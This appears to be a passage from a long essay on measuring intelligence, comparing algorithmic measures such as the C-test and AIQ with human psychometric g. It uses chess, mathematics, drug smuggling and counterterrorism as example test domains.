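Before Legg and Hutter published their formula, Hernández-Orallo built a small test on the same mathematics, the C-test of 1998. It consisted of letter series like those in IQ tests. The series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. The test measures complexity by adding the length of a program that generates the series to the logarithm of the program's running time. A computer can calculate this measure, which is due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, because it avoids the problem of programs that run for ever.

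Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, extended the idea to tasks in which the subject acts and gets rewards. They wanted one test for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials, at any level of ability and any speed. An examiner could stop their *anytime test* at any moment and still get a score, though a longer test would give a more accurate one. To make this feasible, the test adjusts the complexity of its tasks to the subject's performance. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do.

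Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also put conditions on the environments. An environment must respond promptly, separate better agents from worse ones, and be balanced, so that an agent acting at random neither gains nor loses on average. The class of environments designed for the test excludes any in which an agent can get stuck in permanent heaven or hell. This rules out the device that Leike and Hutter's examples used five years later. The exclusion is itself a choice of domains, though, and a debatable one for the practical pair, because a smuggler who is arrested can't try again.

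Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, stayed closer to the formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) avoids calculating K by generating programs at random, one symbol at a time. This method rarely produces long programs, so averaging an agent's rewards over the sample gives shorter programs more weight. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, plus an instruction they added for random output. They discard programs that run for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, and they run each program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour averages zero.

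Legg and Veness tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. They used fewer for the slowest agent, MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From worst to best, these were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward of each action, several versions of a standard learning algorithm, and MC-AIXI. In shorter runs MC-AIXI no longer came first, because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn, while the other agents kept their order. Changing the time allowed for learning can therefore change a ranking, just as reweighting domains can.

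Small changes to the BF machine, such as a larger set of symbols or a different order of outputs, made no qualitative difference. Legg and Veness call this a single data point in favour of simple machines, though an encouraging one because BF was the first machine they tried. All of the variants were still BF, so the results don't test the effect of switching to a quite different language, which is more worrying. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, might favour environments made of lists, and one resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, might favour logical puzzles. Someone trying to raise an agent's score would then train it for the kind of environment the machine favoured.

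Pereyda and Holder, whose Artificial Intelligence Quotient is also abbreviated AIQ, object that random sampling rarely produces a complex domain, and that the programs it does produce have so little meaning that a poor score doesn't show what an agent is bad at. They start from existing tests instead and calculate two quantities. For complexity, they train neural networks of many sizes on a domain and record the smallest one that reaches each level of performance. For dissimilarity, they train a system on mixtures of two domains and measure how far its performance departs from a straight line between its scores on each domain alone. They use these quantities to place each domain at a point in a space, move the points towards the origin according to the agent's scores, and take the volume the points enclose as the agent's AIQ.

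This approach has an advantage over a plain average because a near-copy of a domain adds almost no volume. It also reverses the direction of Legg and Hutter's weighting, since a more complex domain lies further out and can contribute more. In one trial, five systems balanced a pole on a moving cart under three kinds of disturbance. The baseline system had the lowest average but moved up when Pereyda and Holder ranked the systems by volume. Their measure still depends on a reference, but neural networks replace the universal machine in that role. A domain counts as simple if small networks can learn it, and Pereyda and Holder acknowledge that a different pool of agents could change the distances between domains.

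Other researchers keep the form of the equation but drop the simplicity weights. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a study of energy use, starts from Legg and Hutter's sum and notes that nobody can compute it. It replaces the sum with a finite list of tasks, and whoever writes the list directly chooses a difficulty weight for each task.

### Humans against a simple learning program

Legg and Hutter left open how a human would score. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments. But because the human brain is specialised for the human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might have more universal intelligence than people.

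In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified form of the anytime test to 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They compared them with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it after every step.

Each subject moved between cells connected by randomly generated links. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in repeating patterns, with Good leaving positive rewards and Evil negative ones. Subjects could see everything on the screen but didn't know which character was which. The experimenters drew both as neutral symbols so that humans couldn't recognize Evil from a picture such as a skull. The test used seven environments, each with three to nine cells, and 350 moves in total. Rewards ranged from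 −1 to 1, and random play would average zero.

| | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.26 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.44 |

Q-learning did slightly better than the human participants, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.506). With only 20 people, the experiment can't show that the two perform equally, but it makes a large human advantage on these tasks unlikely. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, so the complexity measure tracked difficulty.

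Some details of the experiment favoured the program. The experimenters had given Q-learning the best of 400 combinations of settings they tried, while the humans got a page of instructions. They had also greatly simplified the tasks. Good and Evil repeated fixed patterns and never reacted to the subject, and the generator couldn't produce every computable environment. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and the scores didn't reflect the real difference between it and humans, so they concluded that the tests were probably not general enough. Legg and Veness suspected that environments with simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

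Both explanations are plausible. The tasks have at most nine cells and two characters on fixed loops, so a table of expected rewards can capture much of what matters. They also give people no chance to use their knowledge of objects, language or other people's intentions, which Q-learning lacks. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the tasks than about people or Q-learning. It also doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's formula, because its environments came from a much narrower set than theirs.

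Insa-Cabrera and colleagues judged the tasks inadequate because humans didn't win, and Legg and Veness took it as a good sign that their agents finished in the expected order. If researchers accept a set of tasks only when it ranks agents as they already would, the formula doesn't settle the ranking, and they can't use the tasks to find out that their own ranking is wrong. Some checking of this kind is reasonable, since a thermometer that read higher in ice than in steam would be broken. But it is much safer when comparing a calculator with a person than when comparing two agents whose order is in dispute.

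### A reference machine made of human culture

In October 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a new C-test that replaces the minimal machine with a language model, which runs descriptions in ordinary English as if they were programs. A description takes few bits if the model assigns its wording a high probability after seeing the start of the sequence. To this length, the test adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes to produce the answer. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on this machine, while a program for a minimal machine would have to spell out every monarch.

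The test accepts a series only if no other description of similar complexity predicts a different continuation. It would reject a, b, b, c, c, because the rule "the nth letter n times" continues with c, while "one a, then each letter twice" continues with d. The same idea is useful for any simplicity weighting, because when one explanation is far simpler than the others, a moderate change in the machine used to measure simplicity won't alter the right answer.

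Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models, using a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters as the reference. Scores fell as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.79), which is good evidence that the bits measure difficulty for systems of this kind. The ranking of the models was also close to that of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI (a correlation of 0.76). This shows agreement with other benchmarks, but they may share the same bias towards human knowledge.

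That bias is intentional. Hernández-Orallo wants "simple" to mean simple for someone who has absorbed human culture, and criticises SuperARC, a rival test that uses mostly binary sequences, for treating shared knowledge as contamination. This seems sensible for comparing language models. But an intelligent alien, or a rat, would do badly on a task about the kings and queens of England, so using the new test means giving up the aim of measuring every possible mind neutrally.

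### Where chess, mathematics, smuggling and counterterrorism would fall

Suppose the rules of chess, an opponent and a reward for winning take 2,000 bits to describe on some simple machine. The weight of chess is then 2^(−2,000), while a coin-guessing game that takes 20 bits gets 2^(−20), so even perfect chess would add almost nothing to the total score. The same would be true of the other three example domains. In the AIQ, nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found many environments incomprehensible by 30 symbols.

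If the test includes only the four domains and keeps their relative weights, a simple machine gives much more weight to the formal pair. The rules of chess are short, and so are the rules for checking a proof. Even a perfect chess opponent has a short program, because it can search every possible game and K does not count running time. Smuggling takes longer to describe because it involves a border, vehicles and customs officers who get bored or suspicious. In the earlier table, mind A overtakes B once the formal domains get more than about 53% of the weight. If chess and mathematics have equally long programs and each practical domain needs just one more bit, the formal share is 67%. If each practical domain needs ten more bits, the formal share is 99.9%, and A scores about 92 to B's 48.

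A smuggling task takes many bits to describe, even though the laws of physics may be quite short and a program for the whole universe would include every smuggler in it. The environment also has to place the agent in a particular person's position at a particular border, and picking that position out of a universe takes many more bits.

A different reference machine could restore weight to the practical domains. If the machine is a language model, "get a suitcase of cocaine through an airport" is a short, ordinary phrase, not much more complex than "win a game of chess against a strong player". Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely an agent is to meet it. This would suit most users better. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that agents with prior knowledge of the Earth do better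 here than AIXI would, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. But the machine's designers would need to know how often agents face driving, smuggling or chess, and would have to decide whose lives to base those frequencies on.

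## What a century of human testing shows about the choice of tests

Psychologists have had to choose tasks and weights ever since they began testing people. Unlike anyone designing a test for all possible minds, they can check how much the choice of tests changes the ranking, because thousands of people have each taken dozens of different tests. The ranking usually changes much less than you would expect from the example of minds A and B. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated, such as defining words and picturing how an object would look when rotated.

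### How a general factor comes out of test scores

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, after comparing schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling musical pitches apart. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they are unrelated. All of Spearman's correlations were positive, from 0.83 between classics and French down to 0.40 between music and pitch. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, count hundreds of later studies with the same result, which they call perhaps the most replicated finding in psychology.

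Spearman proposed that every test draws on one shared ability, which he called g, plus something specific to that test. If two tests share only g, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with g. Psychologists call a test's correlation with g its *g loading*.

Suppose that tests 1 and 2 correlate at 0.56, tests 1 and 3 at 0.48, and tests 2 and 3 at 0.42. The loading of test 1 is then √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42), or 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 and 0.6 for tests 2 and 3. With more tests, no set of loadings fits every correlation exactly, so researchers use *factor analysis*, a family of methods for finding the loadings that fit best. In Spearman's data, the loadings are 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. Their product is 0.62, close to the actual correlation of 0.63.

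A person's g score is a weighted sum of test scores, in which tests with higher loadings generally count for more. Factor analysis derives these weights from data, so nobody has to decide whether French matters more than music. French gets more weight because it correlates more closely with the other subjects. But the weights still depend on which tests are included. If Spearman had included five more tests of musical skill, music would probably have had a higher loading.

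A single shared factor, g, does not fully explain the correlations among tests. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than their g loadings predict. Most current models therefore have layers, with individual tests at the bottom, broad abilities such as verbal skill above them, and g at the top. In a varied set of tests, g usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in people's scores.

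Kovacs and Conway stress that, as a matter of mathematics, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test whenever all the correlations between the tests are positive. Finding a g in a new set of tests is therefore no evidence that it is the same g. The factor also describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike would therefore still have mental abilities but would not have g.

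### Different batteries, nearly the same g

Spearman wrote that for measuring g "any test will do just as well as any other", as long as its correlation with g is equally high. He called this principle the *indifference of the indicator*. *Intelligence Process vs. Content and Academic Performance*, which quotes the passage, argues that it is silly to extend the principle to practical assessment, because the best predictor of a particular kind of performance is a test that matches its content and breadth.

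The principle is more plausible for a test battery than for a single test. A test with a loading of 0.6 is a poor measure of g, because 64% of the variation in its scores comes from something else. In a battery, these other influences partly cancel out. If each of n tests has a loading of 0.6 and their specific parts are unrelated, the total score correlates with g at √(0.36n / (0.36n + 0.64)). The correlation is 0.60 for one test, 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen.

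Positive correlations also make the weights less important. Suppose that people's scores in chess, mathematics, smuggling and counterterrorism all correlated with one another at 0.5. One tester gives chess and mathematics 80% of the weight, and another gives smuggling and counterterrorism 80%. Their totals would still correlate at 0.87. If the scores follow a bell curve, the testers would disagree only about one time in six on which of two randomly chosen people did better. If the four domains were unrelated, they would disagree about one time in three.

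In 1938 the statistician Samuel Wilks proved that when tests correlate positively, the correlation between totals computed with any two sets of positive weights approaches 1 as the number of tests grows. Psychologists had often defended g by showing that different methods of factor analysis gave nearly the same scores, but Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues note in *Just one g* (2004) that Wilks's theorem already guarantees this agreement. A better check is to give the same people several batteries designed by different psychologists and compare the g from each.

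Johnson and colleagues compared the g factors from three test batteries taken by 436 adults in the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, mostly separated twins and their spouses. The participants took 42 tests over six days. One battery emphasised inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, another emphasised nonverbal reasoning and visual patterns, and the third, Wechsler's adult test, was fairly balanced between these areas. No task appeared in more than one battery, though all three tested vocabulary in some form. The three g factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

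*Still just 1 g* (Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard, 2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The g factors of four batteries correlated with one another at 0.95 or more. The g factor of the fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, correlated with the others at 0.85 on average and 0.77 at the lowest. This test has only four tasks, all puzzles about completing patterns of shapes.

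Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, attribute the weaker result to the small number of tasks. Johnson and her co-authors also blamed the tasks' similarity, which seems the more important reason. If all four tasks depend on skill with patterns, factor analysis can't separate that skill from g. Raymond Cattell designed the test to depend as little as possible on language and schooling, and leaving out so much content seems to have made it a worse measure of what the other batteries share.

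Correlations near 1 also overstate how closely people's actual scores agree, because they are correlations between estimated factors, from which the statistical model has removed measurement error and what is specific to each test. *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites* compared longer and shorter versions of IQ scores from the same battery. In one battery, IQs based on 14 and 7 tests correlated at 0.95, but a person's two scores still differed by 3.7 points on average. In the Stanford–Binet, another standard battery, IQs based on ten tests and two tests correlated at only 0.76. At that correlation, the two versions would rank more than one in five pairs of people in opposite orders.

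Floyd and colleagues measured how much a test's loading on the general factor depends on the other tests in the battery. Using data from 1,409 Americans aged 20 to 39, they added each of seven tests in turn to randomly chosen sets of two, four or eight others. A speed test called Visual Matching had a loading of 0.70 in a battery where half the tests were timed for speed, and 0.45 in one made up mostly of knowledge, language and memory tests. The loading of Verbal Comprehension changed the other way, from 0.79 to 0.93. The psychologist John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data, wrote that a general factor is "flavored" by what goes into it.

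When the battery had only two other tests, the loading of Verbal Comprehension ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. Floyd and colleagues still considered loadings highly dependable when the selection of tests was larger and more varied. Major (2010) was less satisfied. In *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, he repeated the experiment with 433 people from the Minnesota study, then compared g scores from small batteries with g from a model of the full set of tests.

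| Tests in the battery | Average correlation with g from the full set |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.81 |

These figures slightly overstate how well the small batteries do, because their tests were also part of the full set. Major concluded that small batteries aren't accurate enough for research on the nature of g. Nine random tests rank people quite well, though at a correlation of 0.93 about one pair of people in eight would still switch order.

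Spearman's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* says that a battery has to be varied as well as large, and rejects the idea that any test will do. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, reports that choosing one diverse battery over another makes no substantial difference to how people rank on g.

### What could produce the correlations

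Different test batteries could agree without all measuring one thing in the brain. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways of understanding g. It could be like temperature, which makes several thermometers agree because it causes all their readings. Or it could be like an economic index, which summarises the performance of many companies without causing it. In the first case, the choice of tests affects only how accurately we measure g, but in the second it can change what g summarises.

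Researchers have proposed many candidates for a single cause of g, including mental processing speed, brain size and the efficiency of nerve signals, but none is generally accepted. Kovacs and Conway mention the condition of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, as a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the differences in g.

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate without a single common cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each test uses a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If one test uses a fraction p of all the bonds and another uses a fraction q, and every bond matters equally, their expected correlation is √(pq). For example, a test that uses 64% of the bonds and one that uses 36% would have an expected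 correlation of 0.48.

If two tests use shares p and q of the bonds, Thomson's model predicts that they will correlate at √(pq). This is the product of √p and √q, so Spearman's model gives the same correlation when the tests' loadings on g are √p and √q. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, correspond to tests that use 64% and 36% of the bonds. Thomson's model also predicts that large, varied batteries will agree, because each uses most of the bonds and so its total depends on how good a person's bonds are overall. Statisticians have since proved that test scores alone can't distinguish Thomson's model from Spearman's.

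The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although under the model they should use few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they should use nearly the same bonds. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the loss of widely shared bonds should weaken many. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the evidence behind these objections is solid. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021), Conway, Kovacs and colleagues also object that Thomson never said what the bonds were, so nobody could apply the model to real mental processes.

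Kovacs and Conway proposed *process overlap theory* to fill that gap. In this theory, solving a test item requires both processes specific to one domain, such as spatial or verbal ones, and general processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. None of the several general processes is necessary for every item, but tests of all kinds often require them, which creates correlations between tests with quite different content.

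The theory also treats processes such as attention as a bottleneck. A strong spatial process can make up for another that is weak, but not for poor attention. The chance of solving an item is the product of the chances of succeeding in each domain it involves. Someone with a 90% chance on the spatial part of a puzzle and a 50% chance on the attention part will solve it 45% of the time. Poor attention would lower that person's scores on verbal and numerical items too, which could look like a lack of general intelligence.

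Kovacs and Conway also use brain damage as evidence, but against a single general ability. Some injuries impair spatial skill and leave verbal skill intact, and others do the reverse, which shouldn't happen if both depend on the same ability. They add that scores on pattern-completion tests have risen by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while vocabulary and mental arithmetic gained only two or three points in half a century. Defenders of g can reply that such changes affect the specific abilities below g. A layered model allows this reply, but it makes g harder to test.

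The third alternative is *mutualism*, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed from ecology. A lake with clean water tends to have more plants and more fish as well, but there need be no single quality of the lake that causes all three. They may just help one another. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. In the model, each ability xᵢ grows according to

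dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here aᵢ is the ability's growth rate, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it grow. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Suppose a child has two abilities, each with a limit of 100 and a help value of 0.3. Both level off at about 143. If another child differs only in having a limit of 110 for the first ability, the first levels off at about 154 and the second at about 146, so extra capacity in one raises both. If the two limits vary independently and equally across children, the adult abilities will correlate at 0.55. In a larger network, each ability depends partly on the limits of all the others, so varied test batteries will again tend to agree. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that when every ability helps every other equally, the model predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single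 factor with equal loadings.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to follow people over time or study the processes inside them, and the results so far are unclear. A study by Ren and colleagues (2026) seemed to show that fluid intelligence and associative learning, the ability to learn which things go together, strengthened each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026) reanalysed the data with five statistical models, and only the model from the original study suggested such an effect. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) found that g describes differences among children well but doesn't by itself organise how any one child develops. It also found that the influence of one ability on another changes with age, and that attention isn't always what limits performance. Simple versions of mutualism and process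 overlap therefore don't fit these findings well either.

The results from Minnesota and the Netherlands show that, for people like those tested, a tester can often choose between batteries without knowing what causes intelligence. The results don't show that it has a single cause, because the three alternatives all predict positive correlations and agreement between varied batteries.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll list of abilities

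Factor analysis can also produce a list of domains. Tests that correlate especially strongly with one another form a group, and each group defines a broad ability. The most widely used list of this kind is the *Cattell–Horn–Carroll* (CHC) taxonomy, which combines Carroll's reanalysis with earlier work by Cattell and his student John Horn. Cattell had distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is learned knowledge. The taxonomy has about ten broad abilities, with many narrower ones below them and usually g above.

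| Broad ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Work out the rule behind a set of shapes |
| Comprehension–knowledge | Explain what words mean |
| Short-term memory | Repeat a list of numbers backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Learn a set of names and recall them |
| Visual processing | Choose the pieces that make up a shape |
| Auditory processing | Join separate speech sounds into a word |
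| Processing speed | Find matching numbers quickly |
| Reaction and decision speed | Press a button when a light comes on |
| Quantitative knowledge | Do written calculations |
| Reading and writing | Spell words and understand a passage |

This list comes from hundreds of sets of test results, so it has a better basis than one person's opinion about which abilities matter. Conway and colleagues consider it an excellent model of how human abilities correlate, but they object to calling it a theory of intelligence because it doesn't explain how anyone solves a problem.

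The evidence also fits more than one list of abilities. Major uses a rival model that divides abilities into verbal, perceptual and image-rotation groups, with eight narrower factors below them. It does not treat fluid and crystallised intelligence as separate abilities. He also notes that a statistical model needs at least three tests for each broad ability, or 30 for the full CHC list, while a typical study covers only four or five of the abilities. Frazier and Youngstrom, whose work he cites, found that commercial intelligence tests contain fewer distinct factors than their publishers claim.

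The taxonomy is also limited to abilities that psychologists have tested. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgment, which they considered not directly relevant to cognitive ability. To save time and avoid duplication, they also omitted tests of originality, drawing and social perception. These decisions were reasonable, but as a result, the batteries that agreed almost perfectly consisted of short tasks that people can do sitting at a table and that mostly have right answers. None of the tasks involved persuading a stranger or noticing that an informant is lying, which a smuggler or a counterterrorism officer might have to do.

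### Skills that the batteries leave out

Three lines of research compared standard tests with skills people learn elsewhere. Ceci and Liker (1986), in *A Day at the Races*, studied 30 men who regularly went to harness races. They asked the men to predict the betting odds for ten real races from information about the horses, and classed 14 as experts and 16 as non-experts. Both groups had an average IQ of about 100.

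The men then judged 50 invented match-ups between pairs of horses, so that Ceci and Liker could work out how each man combined the information. The experts considered up to seven factors and how these affected one another. For instance, a slow finish counts less against a horse that had to run wide around the others. The complexity of this reasoning was almost unrelated to IQ, and experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

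Detterman and Spry (1988), in *Is It Smart to Play the Horses?*, disputed the study's methods and conclusion. The sample is too small to show that IQ makes no difference. With 14 experts, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The men were also long-standing racegoers, and people who found handicapping too hard may have given up years earlier, which would hide a relationship with IQ. Predicting the odds is also different from picking winners, because the odds depend on how other people bet. But a few clear cases are enough to show that someone with a below-average IQ can reason in a complex way about a familiar subject, and the study provides them.

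Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, found a similar gap within a single school subject, arithmetic. They studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. Researchers posed as customers and asked for prices and change, then later gave the children similar calculations in a formal test. The children got 98% right on the street, 74% right on word problems, and 37% right on bare arithmetic.

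One child worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by adding 35 to the price of three, 105, to get 140. On paper, the same child got 200 for 35 × 4 by adding the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of afterwards. The study included only five children, too few to establish how common this is. However, it compared each child's results on both tests, and the formal test came second, when practice should have helped. The study is good evidence that a written test can badly underestimate someone's arithmetic. Comparing several written batteries wouldn't reveal the problem, because they would all underestimate the same people.

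The evidence on chess comes from a much larger sample. *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne et al., 2016) combined 19 studies with nearly 1,800 participants and sorted the mental tests by CHC ability. Chess skill correlated at 0.24 with fluid reasoning, 0.22 with comprehension–knowledge, 0.25 with short-term memory and 0.24 with processing speed. The overall average of 0.24 means that mental test scores account for about 6% of the variance in chess skill. Of two players, the one with the higher test score would be the stronger at chess about 58% of the time.

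The correlation between chess skill and fluid reasoning was 0.32 in young players and 0.11 in adults. It was also 0.32 in players without official rankings and 0.14 in those with them. Part of this drop is probably statistical, because ranked players differ less in skill, and perhaps also in cognitive ability, and a narrower range lowers correlations. Practice may explain some of the rest, since years of it can make up for a slow start. The results show that chess would be a poor substitute for an IQ test among adults who already play seriously, but they don't show that intelligence is unimportant for becoming good at chess.

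Results from standard mental tests probably agree so well partly because the tests' designers avoid skills that only some people have practised. Most adults in a rich country have had years of exposure to words, numbers and diagrams, but few have studied chess openings or harness racing. Expertise also takes time, and Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues give the example of a chess expert who may have none left to specialise in anything else. Scores on a battery of such specialities could have near-zero or even negative correlations, and the choice of domains would then matter much more.

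### Correlations among people don't have to hold for other minds

For people with similar upbringings and schooling, one varied battery of ordinary mental tests gives much the same ranking as another, and moderate changes in the weights affect it little. This depends on how abilities correlate in that population, so it needn't be true of a different one. When every correlation between domains was 0.5, the two testers who gave 80% of the weight to opposite pairs of domains disagreed about which person ranked higher in one pair of people in six. Now suppose that the correlation within each pair of domains stays at 0.5, but minds that are good at the formal domains tend to be bad at the practical ones, with a correlation of −0.5 between each formal domain and each practical one. With the same tests and weights, the testers' totals would correlate at −0.29, and they would disagree about nearly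 six pairs of people in ten.

Even among humans, the correlations between test scores aren't fixed. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (2024) compared Austrians who took the same test battery in 2005, 2011 and 2018, and found that scores rose while the correlations between different parts of the battery weakened. If these correlations can change within one country in 13 years, there is little reason to expect the same ones in minds that are structured differently and learn differently.

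The possible causes of g also concern how people think, develop and differ from one another. Process overlap depends on the limited attention that people use for both verbal and spatial tasks, and mutualism depends on abilities developing together during childhood. Even a single cause, such as the efficiency of nerve signals, would be one that varies among people. Other minds might have their own general factor, as mice and dogs seem to, but *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* notes that the mechanisms behind it may differ between species. Determining whether AI models have one requires data on those models.

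Vocabulary tests had some of the highest g loadings in the Minnesota study, at 0.81 and 0.82. Among people, knowing many words is a good sign of reasoning ability, probably because people learn most words by working out their meaning from context. A program that looks words up in a stored dictionary would get full marks on the same test, but its score would be no evidence of whether it could work out how a paper shape folds or follow a family tree.

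## How chess, mathematics, drug smuggling and counterterrorism differ as tests

Chess and mathematics have much in common with the tasks in standard mental test batteries, though they are longer and harder. Drug smuggling and counterterrorism are very unlike those tasks, which affects both the abilities they reward and how accurately anyone can score them.

| | Chess | Mathematics | Drug smuggling | Counterterrorism |
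|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed | Fixed for what counts as a proof | Open | Open, within the law |
| Feedback | Clear, within hours | Clear for a finished proof, poor before that | Clear after an arrest, ambiguous otherwise | Rare and ambiguous |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Yes | Yes | Mostly only failures | Attacks yes, prevented attacks seldom |
| Opponent | One, under the same rules | None | Police and rival criminals | People planning attacks |
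| Secrecy | Only the players' plans | None needed | Essential | Essential |
| Trust, money and other people | Not needed during a game | Helpful | Essential | Essential |

Some rows don't neatly separate the formal pair from the practical pair. Chess players study their opponents and prepare surprises for them, much as smugglers and police do, while a theorem doesn't change in response to attempts to prove it. Mathematics also gives worse feedback than the ease of checking a finished proof suggests. Someone who has spent five years on a conjecture without success may not know whether the next idea will work, or even whether the conjecture is true.

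### What traffickers and agencies know

In *From Pablo to Osama* (2006), the political scientist Michael Kenney compares Colombian drug traffickers and terrorist networks with the agencies that fight them. He interviewed officials and former traffickers, and he treats all these groups as organisations that learn from experience. Each side changes its methods in response to the other, which he calls competitive adaptation.

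Kenney argues that the Colombian "cartels" were mostly a myth, and that many small, independent groups ran the trade through personal contacts. To stay secret, people in these groups had to know as little as possible about one another's work, but they also had to communicate to get anything done. Many groups therefore split their workers into separate cells. This limited the damage when the police caught someone, but it also made learning harder, because one cell couldn't hear about another's mistakes. Friends and relatives in different cells partly made up for this by talking to each other.

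Traffickers can't take a dishonest partner to court, so they rely heavily on family, old friends and personal recommendations. Kenney interviewed a man he calls Freddy, who smuggled sugar and cloth for more than a decade before a family friend vouched for him to a large cocaine network. In chess, by contrast, an unknown player can get a published rating after five games against rated opponents, under the rules of the international chess federation (FIDE, 2023).

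A person's score at drug smuggling depends partly on whom they know. Someone with many loyal relatives would probably do better than an equally clever person without them. A tester could try to correct for this by giving every subject the same money and contacts, but winning people's trust is one of the skills involved, so the correction would remove part of what the test is supposed to measure. The result is also harder to credit to one person than a chess result is, because a shipment's success depends on a network whose members may each know only a small part of the plan.

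Romero Cevallos (2010), reviewing the book, lists the different strengths and weaknesses Kenney found in traffickers and agencies. Traffickers choose when to act, need less information than their pursuers, and decide quickly because they have few layers of management. Agencies have force and money and can record and share what they learn much more easily, but they are slow and have to follow laws and procedures. In an earlier article, *When Criminals Out-Smart the State* (1999), Kenney had asked why the Colombian government couldn't reduce drug production by groups that were presumably weaker than it was. Part of the answer may be that most of the traffickers' advantages come from their role and would help anyone in it.

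Kenney also thinks that agencies fall into "competency traps", repeating militarised enforcement because they are good at it, without asking whether it achieves its purpose. Capturing a famous trafficker is a success that is easy to count. Romero Cevallos writes that after such captures in Colombia, less well-known groups took over, organised themselves in looser chains with no central leader, and moved growing quantities of drugs. During those years, an agency would have scored very well on captured leaders but badly on the flow of drugs.

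### Knowledge that doesn't fit in a manual

After the book, Kenney spent five months in Britain and Spain interviewing Islamic militants, police officers and intelligence analysts. In the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), he uses the Greek words *techne* and *métis* for two kinds of knowledge such people have. *Techne* is technical knowledge that people can write down in explicit steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Métis* is practical knowledge that people gain through experience, and it varies from place to place.

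Two of al-Qaida's first choices as pilots for the September 11, 2001 attacks had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. In California they needed help to rent an apartment, and they failed to learn English or to fly. Al-Qaida replaced them with men who had lived in Germany for years and already knew how to get by in a Western country. Police also have this kind of practical knowledge, or *métis*. An officer who has patrolled a neighbourhood for years may notice when something is out of place.

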